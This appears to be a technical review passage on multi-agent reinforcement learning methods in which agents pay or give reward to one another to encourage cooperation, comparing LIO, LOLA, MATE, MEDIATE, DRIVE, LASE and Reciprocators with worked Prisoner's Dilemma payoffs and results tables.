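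A search for trained language-model agents that can transfer reward to one another found none. The nearest match, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), has a model choose between task packages that determine how many credits it and another model earn. In one choice, the other model has 20 credits, owes 10 for upkeep at the end of the round, and earns either 0 or 100 depending on the package. These credits are a currency described in a prompt, so they could reinforce behaviour only if someone also used them as reward in training.

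### How LIO differs from LOLA

LOLA differentiates through the other agent's update to adjust its own moves, while LIO does so only to adjust its payments. This matters in games where moves have no influence on the other agent's update. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs, a player without memory gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. No change in a LOLA agent's policy can alter its opponent's next update, so its correction term is zero. A payment for cooperation changes that update directly. *D3C* describes a game with the same property, in which LOLA and two related methods converge to an equilibrium with the highest total loss. Even predicting the opponent's whole course of learning would not help them there.

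If players see the previous moves, a LOLA agent can influence its opponent by making its next move depend on whether the opponent cooperated, which makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent. In the version of the game with this memory, LIO matched the joint reward that LOLA's inventors had reported for LOLA with estimated gradients. Yang and colleagues used the published figures, so this comparison controls the settings less closely than their own runs in Escape Room.

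In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues gave LOLA agents the same give-reward actions as the naive givers. LOLA could then give rewards as well as anticipate the recipient's update, but it found the cooperative solution in only 2 of 20 runs of the one-sided game. In the ordinary game, it sometimes succeeded, but its results varied greatly between runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reward of fixed size is hard to use for shaping, that LOLA lacks the stability that comes from measuring the recipient's real update, and that it doesn't separate giving rewards from choosing moves.

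The cost of giving may also explain the gap between LOLA and LIO. In the earlier calculation for the one-sided game, payments grow only if the cost coefficient is below about 0.16, even at the most favourable stage of learning. LOLA's coefficient is 1, so a giver that looks one update ahead should usually learn to stop paying, however accurately it predicts that update. LIO avoided most of this pressure to stop because it used a separate optimizer for the cost. The gap therefore reflects the separate payment network, the timing and the lower cost together, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

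### Measuring the update instead of predicting it

The closest comparison is between LIO and a version of itself without a validation episode. The one-episode version uses the same episode twice, first to update the recipient and then to estimate how the update affects the giver. It corrects for the change in policy by *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded moves that the update made more likely and less weight to those it made less likely.

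With the same game, recipient and form of incentive function, a giver that did not wait for the recipient's update earned less reward, and its results varied more between runs. It also paid more than it needed to get the recipient to move. Yang and colleagues conclude that waiting for the update lets the giver measure more accurately what a payment achieves.

A calculation suggests why one episode leads to excessive payments in particular. Take the same single-move version of the game as before, in which the recipient pulls the lever with probability $p$. With a separate validation episode, the estimated benefit of a larger payment for pulling averages

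$$1.1\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The payment has an effect only if the recipient pulls in the first episode, and the validation episode provides an independent sample of what a pull is worth. If both estimates come from the same episode, a pull that receives the payment is always followed by the giver's reward of 10. The average then becomes

$$p(1-p)^2$$

ignoring the importance weights, which are close to 1 when updates are small.

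| Recipient's probability of pulling | Separate episodes | Same episode | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 18 times |
| 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 4.5 times |
| 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.125 | 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 1.1 times |

The one-episode giver therefore overestimates the benefit most when the recipient rarely pulls the lever. The cost is the same in both versions, so the overestimate favours larger payments. Importance sampling does not remove this error, because it corrects for the change in the recipient's policy, not for using the same random moves twice. Averaging over many episodes before each update would reduce the error.

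Of these comparisons, this one best isolates a single component, the validation episode. It also shows that the derivative is useful even with a poorer measurement, since the one-episode giver still gave its partner enough reward to get it moving.

No one has tested whether LIO would keep its advantage if both givers were charged equally for giving reward. That would require a naive giver with LIO's light charge and a LIO agent with the naive giver's full charge. According to the derivation, neither would reliably learn to give useful rewards, because the naive giver would have no signal for the benefit of giving and the LIO agent would count too little of it.

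### When the gift is a key

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards also compared several learners in one game, but their gift is an object that another agent needs, not reward. Two agents on a 4×4 grid each get an individual reward for opening their own door, and both get a larger collective reward if both doors open. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it must drop it before the second can open its door. Agents see only the cells around them and cannot tell whether a key on the floor was there from the start or the other agent dropped it.

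A recipient with a frozen policy could still pick up the key and use it immediately, so the gift does not have to shape the recipient's learning. The giver also loses nothing by dropping the key once its own door is open. The collective reward comes in the same episode as the gift, unlike the benefit of a payment in Escape Room.

Malenfant and Richards nevertheless found that all nine algorithms they tried ended up getting the collective reward less often than agents that moved at random. They tested ordinary policy-gradient agents, two forms of PPO (which limits the size of each policy change) and six other methods designed for multiple agents. Several of these, including VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which combine the agents' value estimates into one for the team, stopped dropping the key altogether. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem.

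Policy-gradient agents got the collective reward much more often than random agents once each agent's input included its own last action. Their networks had memory, so the agents could connect a later reward with having dropped the key. When the researchers supplied the last eight actions in shuffled order, success fell almost to zero. The other algorithms still failed when given their action history. Even for policy-gradient agents, success varied greatly between runs.

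To reduce this variation, Malenfant and Richards derived an additional term for the policy gradient. Once agent $i$ has opened its door, the collective reward depends on what agent $j$ does, and agent $j$'s policy changes between updates. Their correction therefore scales the gradient of the expected collective reward, $J_c$, by how certain the other agent's policy $\pi^j_c$ is at the end of the episode:

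$$\frac{\nabla_{\theta^i} J_c(\theta^i)}{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi^j_c(a^j\mid o^j)\right]}$$

As the policy becomes more certain, the denominator approaches zero and the correction grows. A *self-correction* version replaces the other agent's policy with the agent's own, on the grounds that both agents share the collective reward and have the same best policy. This version needs no access to the other agent, but the designer must be able to separate individual from collective reward.

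Over 26,000 episodes, success rates varied least for agents with self-correction. Two versions of LOLA reached similar median success rates but fluctuated much more. The experiments support the self-correction term better than its derivation, which assumes that the episode has already succeeded and that the collective reward itself has a usable gradient. Since self-correction uses only the agent's own policy, its success does not show that predicting another agent's update helps.

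For payments, the failures suggest that it may not be enough for the benefit to fall in the same return as the gift, because the learner must still connect the two. A record of past actions can supply that connection only if the benefit arrives before the episode ends. The naive givers in Escape Room could already observe the running total of gifts to other agents in the current episode, but they remained unreliable because most of the reward those gifts could bring came in later episodes.

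## Experiments with giving rules set by the designer

A designer can have agents exchange reward by a fixed rule, so that they learn only which moves to make and need not learn when to give. Such experiments show how the reward affects the learners that receive it and how large it needs to be. But unless the agents are free to break the rule, the experiments cannot show that a self-interested learner would give reward.

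### Tokens and replies

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, introduced MATE, in which agents send one another *tokens* worth a fixed amount of reward, $x$. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* describes two phases that follow each move:

1. Each agent checks whether its situation is improving, for example by comparing its latest reward with its average in the current episode. If the reward is at least as high as the average, the agent sends a token to every neighbour, meaning every agent it can currently communicate with.
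2. A neighbour that receives a token adds it to its own latest reward and makes the same comparison. It replies with $+x$ if the total is at least its average, and with $-x$ otherwise.

The negative reply works as a fine. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects while its partner cooperates. The defector has done well, so it sends a token. The partner gains $x$ but is still worse off than usual, so its reply is negative and takes $x$ from the defector. Agents lose nothing by sending a positive token, so the exchange can also increase the total reward.

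Let $T$ be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating against a defector. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives formulas for how MATE changes these payoffs. The table applies them to the Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs and a token of 1.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
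| Player cooperates | $R + 2x = 1$ | $S + x = -2$ |
| Player defects | $T - x = -1$ | $P = -2$ |

Cooperating is now better by 2 if the partner cooperates and no worse if it defects. In general, the token must be at least $P - S$ and at least $(T-R)/3$, so 1 is the smallest value that works here.

The table assumes that two defectors exchange no tokens. But the comparison with average reward, taken literally, allows them to, because the reward of an agent that always gets −2 equals its average. If two settled defectors did exchange tokens, each would get $P + 2x = 0$, and a player that switched to cooperating would get only −2, so the tokens would keep both players defecting.

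In three social dilemmas, Phan and colleagues found significantly more cooperation with MATE than with earlier methods in which agents reward one another.

### Setting the value of a token

The original experiments with MATE used only tokens of 1. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) tried eleven token values from 0 to 8 in the Coin Game, where taking a coin of another player's colour reduces that player's reward by 2. They measured cooperation by the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour. A token of 1 worked well with two, four and six agents, but failed in a two-agent version with smaller rewards. Tokens that were too small left the agents selfish, and tokens that were too large also prevented cooperation. The range of values that worked narrowed as the number of agents increased.

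Cooperation also depended on whether the two agents' tokens had the same value. The agents cooperated most when both used 1 or both used 2, and less when one used 1 and the other used 2.

MEDIATE, the method that gives the paper its name, sets the token automatically. Each agent $i$ starts with a token of 0.1. After every ten episodes, it compares its current estimate of its own prospects, $V_{\text{new}}$, with the previous one, $V_{\text{old}}$, and adjusts the token:

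$$x_i \leftarrow \max\left(x_i + 0.1\,\frac{V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}}\,\lvert r_{\min}\rvert,\; 0\right)$$

Here $r_{\min}$ is the lowest extrinsic reward the agent has received. If the estimate rises from 2 to 3 and the lowest reward is −2, the token grows by 0.1.

The agents then agree on the average of their tokens without revealing their individual values. Each agent splits its token into parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends the others to different neighbours. Every agent then announces the sum of the parts it holds. Adding these sums and dividing by the number of agents gives the average. Each agent's next adjustment starts from this average in the *synchronized* version and from its own previous token in the *isolated* version.

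The adjustment keeps the token's value in proportion to the game's rewards but does not measure what effect tokens have, so the agent never learns whether sending them is worthwhile.

Altmann and colleagues compared the methods over eight runs each.

| Method | Own-colour coins, two agents, smaller rewards | Own-colour coins, six agents | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronized | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
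| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |
| Automatic tokens, no agreement | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1192 |
| Gifts from a budget | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1232 |
| Zero-sum gifts | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1230 |
| No payments | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |

An agent that ignores colour collects its own coins about half the time with two agents and a sixth of the time with six. With six agents, LIO, both kinds of gift, and automatic tokens without the agreement step therefore did no better than chance. The result for automatic tokens suggests that equal tokens matter more than finely adjusted ones when there are many agents.

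In Harvest, agents without payments collected more than those with LIO, MATE or synchronized MEDIATE, so the results provide no evidence that any of the exchanges helped. LIO and the gifting methods ran with their original default settings, so further tuning might have improved their results in the Coin Game.

### Exchanging differences in reward

A rule can do without a token value if the size of each payment comes from the rewards themselves. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* introduces such a rule, called DRIVE:

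1. After each move, an agent adds its latest reward to its discounted estimate of what will follow, and subtracts what it had expected before the move. If the result is zero or more, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the number it received from its own average reward in the current round of training, and returns the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it gets back to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

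Take one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agent 1 defects and gets 0, while agent 2 cooperates and gets −3. Suppose agent 1 has been exploiting agent 2 for some time, so that agent 2's average is also −3. Agent 1 has done well and sends 0. Agent 2 has done badly and sends no request, but it replies with $-3 - 0 = -3$. The two rewards become

$$\text{agent 1: } 0 + (-3) = -3 \qquad\qquad \text{agent 2: } -3 - (-3) = 0$$

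When one player defects and the other cooperates, they end up with each other's payoffs. If both cooperate or both defect, their rewards are equal in the long run, so their payoffs don't change. Against a cooperator, cooperating then gives −1 and defecting gives −3. Against a defector, cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives −2.

The agents fully exchange payoffs only if agent 2's average has already fallen to −3. In the calculation above, agent 1's own reward cancels out, leaving it with agent 2's average. If the two had cooperated for nine rounds before agent 1 defected in the tenth, that average would be −1.2, so agent 1 would get −1.2 and agent 2 would get −1.8. Agent 1 would still do worse than by cooperating, but only by 0.2 instead of 2. The rule therefore penalizes a rare defection much less than habitual defection. The paper argues for using an average because a single lucky or unlucky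 step should not trigger a large transfer.

The paper proves that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice in any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming the averages have settled in this way. It states that the mechanism aligns incentives but does not guarantee that learning will converge.

### What happens when the payoffs are rescaled

Multiplying every payoff by 10 leaves a Prisoner's Dilemma strategically unchanged. Under DRIVE, the differences that agents return also grow tenfold, so the incentive to cooperate grows by the same factor as the temptation to defect. Dividing rewards by their typical size during training does not give other methods this property, because a payment with a fixed range still falls out of proportion to the game's other rewards.

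In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma test, LIO cooperated under the original payoffs but cooperated less when the payoffs were rescaled. Further tests changed the rewards during training. Each method was run 20 times, and each run lasted 4,000 epochs of ten episodes. The table shows how three of these changes affect the gain from defecting, which is originally 1.

| Change during training | Factor applied to rewards | Gain from defecting |
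|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | 1 to 0.018 | 1 to 0.018 |
| Stepwise increase | 10 to 13 | 10 to 13 |

LIO could pay at most 3 in this game. If that cap stayed fixed throughout, as the listed settings suggest, no payment could make cooperation worthwhile under the stepwise increase or in the second half of the linear increase. Under exponential decay, the payments would be too large, and even a small payment for the wrong move would outweigh anything an agent could gain or lose in the game itself. The drop in performance therefore shows how much LIO depends on a suitable range of payments. It is weaker evidence about whether LIO can learn whom to pay, because the cap equalled the largest penalty under the original payoffs.

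MATE has the same weakness. A token of 1 is just large enough for the original payoffs, so it becomes too small if they increase at all.

The larger tests used the Coin Game with two and four agents and a Harvest game with twelve. With unchanged rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated the most in all three. DRIVE was slightly ahead in the four-agent Coin Game and MATE in Harvest. When the rewards changed, DRIVE's learning curves hardly changed, except under a fourth schedule whose factor repeatedly fell close to zero. The dilemma nearly disappears at those points, and DRIVE recovered after each one. LIO kept cooperating under every change in the four-agent Coin Game but lost much of its cooperation elsewhere. MATE maintained its cooperation only in Harvest under the linear increase, and sometimes did worse than learners that exchanged nothing.

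The paper's first author, Altmann, also led the work on MEDIATE, and a co-author, Phan, led the work on MATE. The unfavourable results for LIO therefore come from researchers who were proposing alternatives to it. The arithmetic of the cap supports those results, but an independent test with a cap adjusted to the payoffs would be more informative.

### Gifts in proportion to help received

DRIVE compares how well two agents are doing, whatever the reason. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* introduces LASE, in which an agent instead estimates how much each of the others helped it and gives them each a share of its own reward as a zero-sum gift.

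The agent learns a function $Q$ that predicts its own extrinsic return from everyone's moves. To judge another agent $j$, it compares the prediction for the moves actually made with an average over the moves $j$ might have made instead, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. With $N$ agents, the share that agent $i$ gives to $j$ is

$$w^{ij} = \frac{Q(\text{actual moves}) - \text{average of } Q \text{ over } j\text{'s possible moves}}{(N-1)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})}$$

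where $Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the best and worst predictions across $j$'s possible moves. A negative result counts as zero.

For example, suppose an apple-picker expects a return of 10 if its only partner cleans the river and 2 if it doesn't. If the picker thinks the partner has a 25% chance of cleaning, its average expected return is 4, and when the partner does clean, the picker gives away $(10-4)/8$, or 75%, of its reward. If it thinks the chance is 75%, it gives away only 25%, so a partner that helps more reliably gets less for each act of help.

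This limits how much cooperation the rule can sustain. The paper's Prisoner's Dilemma gives a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.2 for exploiting a cooperator, −0.2 for being exploited and 0 for mutual defection. If both players cooperate with probability $p$ and predict each other accurately, a single-round calculation puts the net gain from cooperating at $1 - 1.2p$. Cooperation should therefore rise until $p$ reaches about 0.83 and then stop. Two LASE agents settled higher, at about 0.93, in the experiment, which had 100 rounds per episode and let players see the previous moves.

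LASE collected significantly more total reward than LIO in the Coin Game, a version of Cleanup and two larger games based on the Stag Hunt and Chicken, over five runs per game. This comparison, too, comes from researchers with a competing method. In one run of Cleanup, one of four agents did all the cleaning and received the largest gifts from the other three. When the researchers also replaced the predictions of others' behaviour with the assumption that every move was equally likely, the average share given away in Cleanup rose from 0.346 to 0.457, while performance fell only slightly.

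Two tests placed a single LASE agent among agents that did not use the rule. In the first, the other agents were scripted, and the LASE agent gave more reward to one that always cleaned than to one that always went for apples. In the second, the others were three self-interested learners. Four such learners earned almost no reward in Cleanup, but when a LASE agent took the place of one, one of the remaining three learned to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two picked apples.

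This experiment is good evidence that an agent can change what ordinary learners do by giving them reward, even when that reward is deducted from its own. The two learners that picked apples benefited without giving any reward themselves, which is the free-rider problem that arises among selfish agents that can give reward. The LASE agent gave up reward because its rule required it to, and the experiment did not include an agent that could learn to stop giving.

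### Returning influence through ordinary moves

A designer can also give agents a motive to respond to others without letting them pay one another. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) does this with agents called *Reciprocators*. A Reciprocator is driven by an extra internal reward and affects its partner only through the ordinary moves of the game.

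It first estimates *influence*, which is how much a move changed someone's expected return compared with the average move the same agent might have made. It then keeps a running balance of influence received minus influence returned. At each step its internal reward is

$$r^{\text{internal}}_t = B_{t-1} \times I_t$$

where $B_{t-1}$ is the balance before the move and $I_t$ is the influence of the Reciprocator's own move on its partner. If the partner's past moves have left a balance of 2, a move that raises the partner's expected return by 1 earns an internal reward of 2, and a move that lowers it by 1 costs 2. If the balance is −2, the signs reverse, so the Reciprocator gains by retaliating.

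The internal reward arrives immediately, so it fills the gap in the naive learner's signal. The Reciprocator doesn't need access to its partner's learning rule, parameters or gradients, but it must observe the full state of the game and everyone's moves and rewards, which is more than many agents could see in practice.

In one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learned from exact expected returns. The table shows the average rewards when a naive learner was paired with different partners.

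| Partner | Partner's reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS earned more than the Reciprocator did by exploiting it, while the Reciprocator brought the learner close to mutual cooperation. When the two methods played each other, the Reciprocator largely resisted exploitation, scoring −1.06 to M-FOS's −0.98.

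In the Coin Game, a naive learner collected a larger share of its own coins when it played with a Reciprocator than with M-FOS. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 per 32 steps, compared with a published figure of about 2 for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue the game itself has become cooperative when both players have the internal reward.

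In the same experiment, the built-in motive weakened periodically when the agents learned from sampled play. The Reciprocator at first taught its naive partner to cooperate. As the partner became predictable, its cooperative moves no longer differed from its average behaviour, so they stopped adding to the balance. Extrinsic reward then dominated, and the Reciprocator began to defect. Once the partner responded by defecting too, the internal reward led the Reciprocator to cooperate again, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the internal reward by hand and suggest that an agent could learn to adjust it.

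### When agents can drop the rule

The rules can produce cooperation, but this does not show that a selfish learner would adopt them, because it would have to do better by following the rule than by ignoring it. Phan and colleagues tested MATE when agents could deviate from the protocol and when communication failed. Altmann and colleagues recommend testing MEDIATE against defectors, and the paper on LASE leaves open what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

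*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* analyses deviations in DRIVE but does not test them experimentally. Its results below for a defector and a cooperator use the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above and assume that the averages have settled.

| Behaviour | Defector | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rule | −3 | 0 |
| The defector sends no request | 0 | −3 |
| The cooperator sends no reply | 0 | −3 |
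| Neither takes part | 0 | −3 |

The paper's payoffs suggest that an agent could gain a stable advantage by withholding requests, although the paper argues that it could not, because it would give up the benefits of mutual exchange. If both players are cooperating under the rule, each gets −1. A player that switched to defecting without sending requests would get 0, and could still collect compensation whenever its partner sent a request. An agent that could choose when to take part would do best to send no requests when it is ahead and send them when it is behind, which is roughly the reverse of the rule.

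In larger groups, the penalty still works when some agents deviate. A defector that sends requests loses reward as long as at least one worse-off neighbour replies truthfully. But the paper acknowledges that no scheme based on what agents report about themselves can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request. False replies can also penalise agents that did nothing wrong.

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let agents decide whether to share reward. They trained two actor-critic learners on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under several arrangements.

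| Arrangement | Joint reward per round |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Compulsory equal sharing | −2 |
| Equal sharing in any round where both agents choose it | −4 |
| Trading shares in each other's rewards | −2 |

With compulsory sharing, both agents learned to cooperate. When they could decline to share, both learned to defect without sharing. Kölle and colleagues call this the dominant action, which is right with one exception. Against a partner that defects but offers to share, cooperating and sharing gives −1.5, while defecting without sharing gives −2. This arrangement is not stable, because the partner would do better to keep its reward once the other agent cooperates.

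Trading rewards worked, though the agents learned slowly and at first drifted towards mutual defection. They began each 40-step episode owning all of their own reward and could exchange half of it if both agreed. While both defect, an exchange leaves each agent's reward at −2. After the exchange, each agent gains 0.5 by cooperating, whatever the other does, and neither can undo the exchange alone. In a version of Cleanup, agents chose at the start of each episode how much of their reward to keep, and the higher choice applied to both. Either agent could therefore have prevented sharing, but they shared enough to divide the work. Kölle and colleagues are unsure whether this result was stable.

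These agents did learn to share reward out of self-interest. But the arrangement bound them for later steps of the same episode, so the benefit counted towards the return they were already maximizing. They did not need to anticipate each other's updates, and the trade worked as an agreement, not as a way for one agent to shape the other's learning.
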